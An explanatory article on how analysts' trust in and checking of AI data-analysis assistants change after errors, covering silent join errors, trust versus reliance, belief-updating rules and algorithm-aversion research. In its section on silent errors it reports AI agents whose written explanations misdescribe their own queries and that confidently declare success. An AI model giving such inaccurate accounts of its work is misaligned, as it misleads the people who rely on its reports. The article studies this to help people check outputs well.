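# How analysts' trust in AI data-analysis assistants changes after they see errors

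## Data-analysis assistants, their errors, and how trust in them is measured

A data-analysis assistant is an AI system that turns a request in ordinary language into queries, code, tables, charts or statistical conclusions. Given a question about sales or hospital visits, for example, it finds the tables, writes and runs the code, and reports an answer. These systems are usually right. When they are wrong, they often return a number that looks no different from a correct one, and the analyst discovers the error later or never. Researchers who study trust in these assistants examine whether analysts who discover an error check more afterward, how much more and for how long, or whether they stop using the tool.

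The assistant that OpenAI built for its own staff is a typical recent example, and it works across 70,000 datasets (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*). An employee might ask which taxi routes in New York have the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times. The agent searches descriptions of tables and past queries, picks the tables it needs, writes a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), runs it and writes up the findings. If an intermediate result looks wrong, such as a query that returns no rows, the agent revises the query and tries again.

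Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models handle 95% of the company's internal business queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. On the company's test questions, accuracy once fell from about 95% to about 65% within a month because the notes describing the data had gone out of date. An analyst's month-old impression of the tool's accuracy may therefore be wrong.

### A sales total that is too high

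Suppose an online shop keeps two tables. One has a row for each order, with the amount the customer paid. The other has a row for each product in each order, with the product's category. An analyst asks the assistant for total March sales from orders that included a kitchen product. The assistant joins the tables by matching each order to its product rows, then keeps the kitchen rows and adds up the order amounts.

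| Order | Amount paid | Kitchen products in the order (rows after the join) | Amount the query adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $400 | 1 | $400 |
| 102 | $250 | 1 | $250 |
| 103 | $150 | 2 | $300 |
| 104 | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| Total | **$1,000** | 5 | **$1,150** |

Order 103 contained a frying pan and a kettle. After the join, it appears in two rows, each with the full $150, and the query adds both, so the answer is 15% too high. The database raises no error because the query is valid. Programmers call this a fanout. DZone explains that the joined table has more rows than the original, so sums and counts can include duplicates. The fix is to select each qualifying order once before adding up the amounts.

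This mistake is hard to spot. It makes the total too high but an average taken from the same joined table too low ($230 per order instead of $250), so the analyst cannot rely on looking for figures that are too big. The faulty query also gives the right total in a month when nobody buys two kitchen products, so a correct figure for February is weak evidence that the query is sound.

The $1,150 is a silent error, a wrong result that looks plausible and comes with no error message. Builders of these tools know the problem well. Xu and colleagues list badly matched joins among the faults that can silently invalidate results, and Snowflake, a database company, designed part of its assistant to prevent double counting. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) includes an error similar to the kitchen example, taken from real output by OpenAI's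 Code Interpreter. When asked how many incoming flights each airline had, the assistant counted rows of bookings instead of unique flights.

Silent errors make up a large share of failures. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of DS-STAR, an AI agent for data science, on three sets of test problems. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not give the agent's overall error rate.

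People who write their own queries also make silent errors, in which a query runs cleanly but returns a believable wrong result. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave the same 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial assistant running on GPT-4o in spring 2025, and ten wrote their queries by hand. Of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers, 34 were silent errors, compared with 26 of the 43 wrong answers written by hand. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten assistant users submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, and got 39 instead of 21.

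An analyst who builds a join herself has looked at both tables and may remember that an order can hold several products, but one who receives a finished total from an assistant has to work this out afterwards. The assistant's own account of its work may not help. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes how a written explanation can list trial accounts as excluded when the query includes them. A confident tone doesn't indicate that the analysis is right either. Tang told VentureBeat that OpenAI's agent tends to declare that it has found the right table and go straight into the analysis.

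Assistants also catch many of their obvious errors before anyone sees them. The system that Ipeirotis and Zheng studied withheld queries that would not run, and OpenAI's agent retries when a result looks odd. A wrong but plausible total, such as $1,150, triggers neither safeguard. As these safeguards improve, silent errors should make up a growing share of the mistakes that still reach the analyst, even if the total number of mistakes falls. Anthropic says the failure its safeguards do not fully catch is a plausible wrong answer that people use without objection.

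### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Suppose the finance team tells the analyst that the real figure was $1,000. Her trust may change, meaning her belief or stated confidence that the assistant will be right. Her reliance may also change, meaning whether she acts on the assistant's output, regardless of how much she says she trusts it. Scrutiny is the checking she does before accepting an output, and researchers can measure it by what she checks, how often and for how long.

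Lower trust in an assistant often doesn't lead to less reliance on it or more scrutiny of its output. An analyst may rate the assistant two out of five for trust but, because her manager wants the kitchen figure by noon, paste its answer of $1,150 into the slide without checking it. A colleague may rate the same assistant five out of five and still rerun every total because the finance team insists on it.

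Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, make the same distinction between an attitude and a behaviour, and note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did so. They rated human experts as more trustworthy than AI and yet relied more on the AI, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. Programmers show a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 84% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used or planned to use AI tools, while 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code. (Using a tool is a weaker thing than accepting its output, so the survey suggests a gap without measuring it.)

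How much people check an AI's answers can also be unrelated to how much they trust it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 chatbot users, most of them students, how much they trusted the chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked them before acting on them. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Excluding five respondents who gave the same answer to every item changed it to −0.12, still not distinguishable from zero. The survey used one question per concept and relied on self-reports, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an analyst's trust rating shows how much she checks.

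The analyst who has learned about order 103 might respond with calibrated caution, changing her trust and scrutiny to match what the error indicates about the assistant's reliability. For example, she might start counting rows after every join but still accept simple lookups. She might instead show algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err even though it does better than the alternative. In that case, she might go back to writing every query by hand and make more mistakes than the assistant did. Or she might return to overtrust, which means trusting the assistant more than its reliability warrants. She might count rows for a week and then go back to pasting totals without reading them.

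We can't tell which of these labels applies from her behaviour alone. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, assistant users answered 46% of the questions correctly and people writing by hand answered 64% correctly, though the difference was not statistically significant (n = 20, p = 0.08). An analyst who dropped that assistant may well have made a sound decision. If she dropped an assistant that was right 95% of the time, and did worse by hand, that would be algorithm aversion. Judging her decision requires reliability figures for both the assistant and the alternative, and some account of how far one error should change her estimate of either.

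### Advice, round after round

To watch trust change, researchers need the same person to deal with the same advisor repeatedly. Most use a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the judge) makes the decision and a person or an algorithm (the advisor) offers a view. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), ran a clear example with 87 people in the United Kingdom, each playing the manager of a flood-protection organisation. A round went as follows:

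1. The participant looked at a chart of past river levels and forecast the next turning point.
2. The advisor's forecast appeared, along with its average past error.
3. The participant kept or changed the first forecast and submitted a final one.
4. The participant learned the actual water level and paid a penalty of 50 tokens for every centimetre of error.
5. The next round began, up to a total of ten.

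The fourth step supplies outcome feedback, which is information from outside the advisor that shows whether its answer was right. The researchers planted a bad forecast in the first round, which lost participants 30% of their starting tokens if they followed it, and gave good advice in the other nine. About half of the participants believed that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest believed that it came from a human expert, though the forecasts were identical. Labels were assigned at random, so a reliable difference in how the groups treated later advice suggests that the label caused it. Because the error came first, the only behaviour recorded before participants learned of it was their response to the faulty forecast. The study therefore can't show how they would have treated this advisor after a run of good advice with no earlier error.

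The usual yardstick in such experiments is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = |final judgment − first judgment| ÷ |advice − first judgment|

If a participant first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of the 40 points between them, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, averaging the two numbers gives 0.5, and adopting the advice gives 1. Leffrang and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments typically moved only 30–35% of the way. If the participant sees the advisor make a serious error and in the next round moves from 100 to only 110 on the same advice, the measured response to the error is the drop in her weight from 0.5 to 0.25.

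The formula gives no value when the first estimate equals the advice. It also ignores direction, so a participant who moves from 100 to 80 after seeing 140 also scores 0.5, and researchers have to look at the raw forecasts as well. Nor does it measure whether the change improved the forecast. If the true level was 100, any move from 100 towards 140 made the forecast less accurate.

It also fits data analysis badly. The analyst who asks about kitchen sales usually has no first estimate. If she had calculated $1,000 herself and the assistant answered $1,150, averaging them to $1,075 would make no sense, because one of the queries is wrong and she has to find out which.

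### Ratings, choices and logs

Trust ratings are easy to collect, and researchers can repeat them after every task. They measure what users believe, or are willing to report, but not what users then do. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) directly tested the connection between the two. Participants rated their trust after each problem, and the researchers examined whether higher ratings were associated with a greater likelihood of switching to the AI's answer on the next problem when participants initially disagreed with it.

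Surveys of how much people check AI output can't replace observing what they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. A survey by the consultancy EY, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), reported that fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content. Much of the difference may come from the wording, since "at least some of the time" includes people who check only occasionally.

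In a delegation choice, the user decides before the next task whether to do it herself or give it to the assistant. This measures reliance, and ideally the choice has money at stake. It doesn't record what happens afterward, so an analyst who delegates and then reads every line of the query looks the same as one who delegates and checks nothing. Related measures count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their answer to match it. Raees and Papangelis found each of these in eight of their 22 studies, and point out that neither shows whether the advice was correct. Agreement can also be a coincidence, since an analyst whose own query would have double-counted order 103 would agree with the assistant's $1,150 without relying on it.

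Logs of analysts' checks are the closest measure of scrutiny. They record whether the analyst opened the query, counted the rows or compared the total with another source. Gu and colleagues compiled such a record by hand for 22 analysts at a software company. They recorded each analyst's screen, labelled every stretch of work by whether the analyst was examining the assistant's procedure or the data, and marked when the analyst noticed a problem and when they confirmed or dismissed it.

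A log can show that an analyst looked at a result, but not how well they checked it. Programmers often scan a table to see whether it looks right, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study that found this an effective check and another in which it led to overconfidence in wrong results. The log entry would be the same in both cases. Time is also an unreliable measure, because an analyst who spends longer after an error may be checking better or may just be stuck. Ipeirotis and Zheng found that correct submissions in the assistant group took 374 seconds on average and incorrect ones 456, probably because people who got stuck both took longer and got the answer wrong.

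### Where the evidence comes from

Three kinds of research are relevant to what analysts do after catching an error: experiments with forecasting advice, studies of people taking advice from conversational AI, and observations of people working with data. None includes a direct experiment on how analysts' checking changes after an assistant makes a mistake.

The forecasting experiments have the cleanest designs, but their results need the most care when applied to analysts. Participants make their own estimate before they see the advice, and they learn the correct answer within seconds of giving their final one. The analyst with the kitchen total learns the correct figure only if someone compares her slide with the ledger. Participants also tend to be members of the public with little stake in the task; in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were laypeople or crowd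 workers.

Studies of conversational AI involve a more similar kind of system, but a web search can settle many of the questions they use. The shop's March kitchen sales are not on the web, so an analyst has to check them against the two tables.

In observational studies, researchers watch analysts do analysis work, but only briefly. Gu and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour, used prepared tasks, and opened with a practice problem containing a deliberate error to put participants on their guard. This design is useful for studying how analysts check an assistant's output, but much less suited to showing whether they still check it a month after seeing an incorrect total.

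## How much caution one error justifies

Calibrated caution is a useful standard only if it specifies how much caution an error warrants. The analyst with the kitchen total has to decide how far to lower her estimate of the assistant's reliability and how many of its next answers to check. She can revise her estimate with a standard rule from statistics, and decide when to check by comparing the effort of a check with the harm a mistake would do.

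### Revising an estimate

Let the analyst's belief be the probability she gives to the assistant's next answer being right. Call her belief before the new evidence p, and let S be the number of past answers that this belief is worth. Once she has learned whether some further answers were right, her belief should be:

belief = (S × p + correct answers) ÷ (S + correct answers + errors)

The Beta-Bernoulli rule treats an analyst's earlier opinion of the assistant as if it came from S answers, of which a share p were right, and adds the new answers to that total. With p = 0.9 and S = 10, she starts with nine right answers out of ten, and one error lowers her estimate of the assistant's accuracy to nine out of eleven, or 0.82. If her opinion rests on 50 answers, the same error lowers the estimate to 45 out of 51, or 0.88.

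| Answers her belief is worth (S) | Belief before | After one error | After one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is the right response from someone who has barely used the tool, even though it looks like panic. In every row, the error also moves her belief nine times as far as a correct answer does, because she already expected a correct answer. A user who reacts much more strongly to errors than to successes is therefore not necessarily biased. Recovery is slow for the same reason. Whatever the value of S, it takes nine correct answers to cancel one error at a starting belief of 0.9, and nineteen at 0.95.

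The choice of S is the weakest part of this benchmark. A vendor may have tested its assistant on thousands of questions, but because those questions used other people's tables, an analyst might reasonably give the result only as much weight as ten answers on her own. Researchers can estimate S by asking analysts how likely the assistant is to be right now, and how likely they would think it was if its next answer were wrong. An analyst who says 90% now and 82% after an error has an S of about 10. The benchmark then tests whether she is consistent with her earlier view, which may have been unreasonable. An analyst who starts at 99% with an S of 1,000 will barely lower her estimate after an error, so she may follow the rule perfectly and still trust the assistant too much.

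The rule also assumes that she knows which answers were right. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a related model that gives successes and failures separate weights. Analysts have good reason to do something similar, because an error that the finance team reports is certain, while many of her "successes" are only answers in which she noticed nothing wrong. If a quick look catches half of all errors, an answer that passes it should raise her belief a little under half as much as an answer verified as correct.

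### When a check is worth making

Suppose a check takes 9 minutes, and an uncaught error takes 60 minutes of corrections and apologies. Checking then saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 9/60, or 0.15. Before the kitchen error, the analyst put that chance at 0.10, so she was right not to check, given that estimate.

After the error, with S = 10, the calculation changes:

| Answers checked since the error, all correct | Chance that the next answer is wrong | Check it? |
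|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.167 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.154 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.143 | No |

She should check the next three answers and, if all three are right, stop. A researcher reading her logs would see her check a few answers and then go back to accepting them unchecked, perhaps within the same afternoon. The evidence supports this, even though it looks just like a relapse into overtrust. With S = 50, the error raises the chance of another only to 0.12, so she shouldn't add any checks. If S is 10 and the first of her three checks turns up a second error, the chance rises to 0.25, and she needs eight correct answers in a row to bring it back to 0.15.

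How much an analyst should check depends at least as much on the stakes as on how reliable she believes the assistant is. For a figure in a published annual report, where a mistake might waste 600 minutes, the threshold for checking is 0.015, and she should have been checking even before she saw an error. For a rough query, where a mistake wastes 20 minutes, the threshold is 0.45, and one error shouldn't change whether she checks. Two analysts who check at very different rates may therefore both be well calibrated, and researchers can't tell whether they are without recording how much time a mistake would waste for each.

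The threshold assumes that a check finds every error. If hers finds only 60% of them, she should check only when the chance of an error exceeds 0.25, so this check isn't worth making even right after the kitchen mistake. She would do better to find a more reliable one. The threshold also leaves out what she learns about the assistant from a check, which helps with later decisions and justifies somewhat more checking than the table indicates. Once she stops checking, she no longer counts silent errors, and her belief stays at 0.86 however badly the assistant does. An occasional spot check, even when the chance of an error is below the threshold, guards against this.

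### Errors that come from joins

So far, every answer has counted as evidence about every other answer. But the kitchen error happened because a join repeated order 103, and a query that reads a single table can't fail that way.

Suppose the analyst starts again from 0.9 with S = 10 and verifies ten answers. Four involve joins, and two of those are wrong. The other six use a single table, and all are right. She can pool the ten answers into one belief about the assistant, or keep a separate belief for each kind of query, starting both beliefs from 0.9 with S = 10.

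| Belief about | Correct answers | New belief | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries, pooled | 8 of 10 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Joins | 2 of 4 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Single-table queries | 6 of 6 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 0.06 |

Pooling her beliefs about lookups and joins puts her exactly at the threshold, where checking everything is no better than checking nothing. Either would be a mistake, because checking everything takes nine minutes for lookups that are nearly always right, and checking nothing means accepting joins that she should expect to be wrong about one time in five. If she keeps the beliefs separate, she checks only the joins.

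An analyst is right to judge the assistant's reliability separately for each kind of query when the cause of its errors is specific to one kind. But if the assistant misread which month the fiscal year starts in, or if the notes describing the data are out of date, an error in a join is also a reason to trust its single-table queries less. Pooling the evidence across kinds of query also makes sense when she has seen too few answers of each kind to judge them separately.

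She can't tell from the counts alone which situation she is in. If joins and single-table queries were equally error-prone, two errors among these ten answers would both fall in the four joins 13% of the time (6 of the 45 possible pairs). She is justified in judging joins separately because she knows they can duplicate rows. Without that knowledge, a sensible compromise would be to count an error in a join fully against joins and only partly against everything else.

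Knowing the cause of the error also helps her more than any count of right and wrong answers could. A run of correct single-table answers doesn't make a double count in the next join less likely. But she now knows what to look for, and comparing row counts before and after a join might take one minute instead of nine. A one-minute check is worth doing whenever the chance of the error it targets is above about 0.017, so she can reasonably run it on every such join from now on. Beyond that, calibrated caution may require very little general suspicion.

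### When old evidence stops counting

The Beta-Bernoulli rule weights last year's answers the same as this morning's. This is correct only if the assistant's reliability stays the same, and Anthropic's trouble with out-of-date notes shows that it may not.

Suppose an analyst has verified 200 of an assistant's answers and found 180 right, just before its accuracy falls to 65%. If she gives all 200 full weight, she will have to verify about 50 more, 17 or 18 of them wrong, before her estimate of its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If she treats her past experience as worth only ten answers, her estimate will fall that far after about three more. Giving past experience more weight protects her from overreacting to bad luck but makes her slower to notice real deterioration. After a software update or a change to the tables, she has good reason to give it less weight.

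People seem to weight recent experience heavily. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models of how people learn, using data from 240 Australian undergraduates. The students classified ships with an automated aid (not a language model), learned after each classification whether the aid had been right, and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning.

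The model that fitted best overall builds on the delta rule, in which each outcome closes a fixed fraction of the gap between belief and outcome:

new belief = old belief + rate × (outcome − old belief)

A correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0. If the belief is 0.9, an error lowers it to 0.87 at a learning rate of 0.03 and to 0.59 at a learning rate of 0.35. The version that ranked first in seven of the eight conditions runs a slow learner and a fast learner side by side and switches to the fast one when their estimates differ by enough. Their average learning rates were close to 0.03 and 0.35 in most conditions.

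Strickland and colleagues also tested the fixed-reliability Beta rule. Among the 83% of students for whom one model clearly won, the rule best described between 0 and 9%, depending on the condition. Even when the aid's reliability stayed at 75% throughout, the figure was 4%. Those students could not have known that the reliability would stay constant, so discounting old evidence was a reasonable precaution. Departures from the rule are therefore weak evidence of irrationality unless people have reason to believe the system is stable.

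### How far people move after feedback

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with the benchmark. The researchers recruited 240 US adults online to work with a simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. The assistant in the image task most closely resembles a data-analysis assistant that is usually right.

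Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant's next answer was to be right, and what their estimate would be after one correct answer and after one error. The values of p and S came from these estimates. On each trial, participants chose to answer themselves or delegate, saw the correct answer alongside the assistant's, and reported their belief again from 0 to 100.

Biswas and colleagues measured how far reported beliefs moved for each point of movement that the rule required. A slope of 1 would mean that participants followed the rule, and a lower slope would mean that they reacted too little. The slope was 0.52 in the main analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 under other ways of estimating S. At about that slope, beliefs would drop by around four points when the rule required a drop of eight. Because S came from participants' own predictions of how they would react,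 they reacted too little by their own standard. Participants who thought the assistant was more accurate delegated more to it.

An average of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that some reports move fully and others don't move at all. To find out which, the same researchers reanalyzed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026). The reported belief did not change at all after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. The slope in this analysis was 0.494 overall (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.586). Among reports that did change, it was 0.949 (0.831 to 1.081), close to the benchmark.

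A participant may learn from feedback without changing her report. Suppose she follows the rule exactly, with p = 0.9 and S = 50, but rounds her reports to the nearest five. One error lowers her belief to 88.2%, and she reports 90 again. A second error lowers it to 86.5%, and she reports 85. She seems to have ignored the first error, and her report then falls five points after the second, when the rule called for less than two. Such rounding makes people look unresponsive on some trials and overresponsive on others, and the slope of 0.949 comes only from trials on which the report changed. The data therefore don't show that people ignore most feedback and respond correctly to the rest. Biswas and colleagues treat the slope as a description of the reports and don't claim that people privately learn at nearly the ideal rate.

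Boredom or the design of the scale could also produce flat reports. Strickland and colleagues cite an argument that a slider that starts at the participant's last answer discourages small changes. In their own data, the slider reset to 50 before every report.

Rounding probably doesn't explain everything, however. Some participants never changed their stated beliefs within any of the three tasks, though the feedback they saw was about as surprising as everyone else's. They and the other participants started out almost equally far from the assistant's actual accuracy, but by the end of a task their stated beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

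The main limitation for the analyst's question is that these slopes combine reactions to errors with reactions to correct answers. We can't conclude from a slope of one half that people lower their belief by half the right amount after an error. In the reanalysis, people were somewhat more likely to change their report after a wrong answer than after an equally surprising correct one, which hints that errors count for more. People may be especially sensitive to failure, or those near the top of the scale may have little room to go up. Neither explanation would by itself amount to algorithm aversion.

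Willingness to pay offers a rough comparison that doesn't depend on a belief scale. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who took the observed success rate at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. A prior opinion with as much weight as the ten diagrams would halve the total fall from $0.20 to $0.10, which is still more than the observed $0.06. This looks like underreaction again, but participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about their prompting would lower the bids and shrink the differences between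 them.

Expectations help explain why the same error affects people differently. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied people who were trying to detect deepfakes with advice from an AI. Using a computational model of participants' choices, the researchers found that willingness to agree with the advice depended on trust, which shifted over the session according to what participants expected of the AI's ability. This pattern is compatible with calibrated caution. Under the benchmark with S = 10, a belief of 0.9 should drop by about eight points after an error, but a belief of 0.6 by only five or six, so people who expected more of the assistant should lose more trust when it fails.

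### From one kind of task to another

An analyst who judges an AI's joins and lookups separately is doing something people find difficult. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers in January 2023 to estimate how well an AI or another person had done on trivia about art history, video games, cities and maths. The researchers used language models of that time and matched them to the humans' accuracy on each topic. Two thirds of participants saw the actual scores after each of 16 question sets.

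Participants who saw the scores formed different estimates for different topics. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together far more than a person's, although the true patterns were similar. When the AI did poorly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, including those for maths and video games, which were already too low. An analyst would be doing the same if they started checking single-table lookups because a join went wrong.

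The experiment with grammar, travel and images shows the same tendency on a smaller scale. A participant whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because participants thought they were dealing with a single assistant, and its record on the last task was some evidence until they had seen it attempt the new one. It is sensible to start a new task by giving the earlier record some weight, but it would be a mistake to keep doing so after the new task has supplied its own evidence.

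Pooling can also inflate trust. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people predicting where else a language model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. These predictions followed consistent patterns but often didn't match the models' abilities. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the size of the mismatch may have changed. An analyst can still make the same mistake when she watches an assistant carry out a difficult regression and concludes that she needn't check how it added up the kitchen orders.

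## Algorithm aversion: giving up on a tool after seeing it err

The analyst who learned about order 103 might stop using the assistant and write every query herself. Whether that is a mistake depends on which of them makes more errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, argued that people tend to get this decision wrong, for the following reasons:

1. People who watch an algorithm work see it make mistakes, since almost no algorithm is perfect.
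2. They lose more confidence in the algorithm than they would in a human who made the same mistakes.
3. They therefore choose the human, even when the human is the worse forecaster.

### Five forecasting experiments

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of an MBA admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's percentile rank for success among their classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students and career progress. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts, using the records of hundreds of students.

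Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then made a binding choice to be paid according to either the model's forecasts or their own for ten new applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

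The other studies changed the task or the human forecaster. In two of them, online participants forecast each US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. In the last, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study.

| Study | Participants | Forecast | Average error, model and human | Fall in share choosing the model after seeing both perform |
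|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA success | 22 and 27 percentiles | about 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | MBA success | 23 and 29 percentiles | no comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | Airline rank | 4.5 and 8.9 ranks | about 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline rank | 4.3 and 8.3 ranks | about 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | MBA success (human is a stranger) | 22 and 27 percentiles | about 23 points |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics. It compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model perform, and assumes that between 30% and 70% of the people compared chose the model. In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters and only the pay rule varied, so the study can't measure a fall.

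People were clearly less willing to use the model after seeing it perform, but seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce their willingness to rely on the human. Avoiding the model also cost them money. In Study 1, its forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own.

Most of the people who rejected the model had not seen it lose. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model win were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11).

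### How much confidence people lost

The evidence that people forgive humans more readily is weaker. In Study 1, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model, a fall of 0.55. The corresponding fall in participants' confidence in themselves was 0.23. In Study 4, where the human was a stranger, the falls were much closer, at 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the human. Participants in Study 1 may therefore have been more forgiving of the human partly because they were judging themselves.

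People also expected more of the model to begin with, so it had further to fall. Their estimates of its accuracy can be set against what it achieved:

| Forecaster and measure | Expected by the control group | Expected after seeing it perform | Actual | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, within 5 percentiles (Study 1) | 47% | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| Self, within 5 percentiles (Study 1) | 37% | 27% | 14% | 42% |
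| Model, exact ranks out of 50 (Study 3b) | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 62% |
| Self, exact ranks out of 50 (Study 3b) | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 57% |

In the airline task, people corrected their views of the model and of themselves by nearly the same proportion, while in the MBA task they corrected their view of the model more. They remained too optimistic in all four rows. Much of the loss of confidence therefore made their views more accurate, and the participants who saw the model miss most of its targets were right to think less of it.

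Their mistake was more in how they judged their own forecasting. People in Study 1 who saw only the model's forecasts guessed that it would be within five percentiles of the actual result 28% of the time and that they would be 33% of the time, so betting on themselves made sense to them. But they had just seen 15 of the model's forecasts and none of their own, and their real success rate was about 14%. An analyst can make the same mistake when the finance team reports the assistant's double count but nobody has ever audited the queries she writes by hand.

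Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why people choose the human over the model. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but they still bet on the human most of the time. People seem to favor the human even when they are equally confident in both, though participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

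People's confidence in themselves also matters. Study 2 varied the pay rule and found that people paid for landing within 20 percentiles, an easier target, chose the model less often than people under the other two rules, although the difference from the five-percentile group was not quite significant (p = 0.059). They were more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. Analysts may therefore be quickest to drop an assistant for queries they consider easy, whether or not they write those queries well.

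### Preference for algorithms before they fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in these experiments who hadn't seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The experiments therefore don't show that people distrust algorithms in general, though they are often cited as proof of it. In Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments, people preferred algorithmic advice when they knew nothing of the advisor's record.

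In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When given a choice of advisor, 39 of 52 people picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average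 they predicted that people would favour human advice.

Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, also failed to reproduce a general preference for human forecasting advice. So an analyst who abandons an assistant after an error probably didn't already distrust it, and a survey of attitudes before the error would not have revealed the problem.

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Analysts usually face a similar choice, between the assistant's answer and their own query. Analysts are also professionals, and in the same research, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

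### When the choice comes round again

Participants in the 2015 studies chose a forecaster once and could not switch, whereas an analyst can stop using an assistant and try it again later. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, studied a repeated choice of this kind, using 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could follow an algorithm or rely on their own judgment. Patients cut their use of the algorithm after its mistakes by less than they raised it after their own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people punished algorithms more than themselves.

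In a hypothetical example, a patient uses the algorithm for 60% of doses. One of its mistakes lowers that to 58%, and one of her own raises it to 64%. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, her use of the algorithm will increase over time, even though each of its mistakes reduces it slightly.

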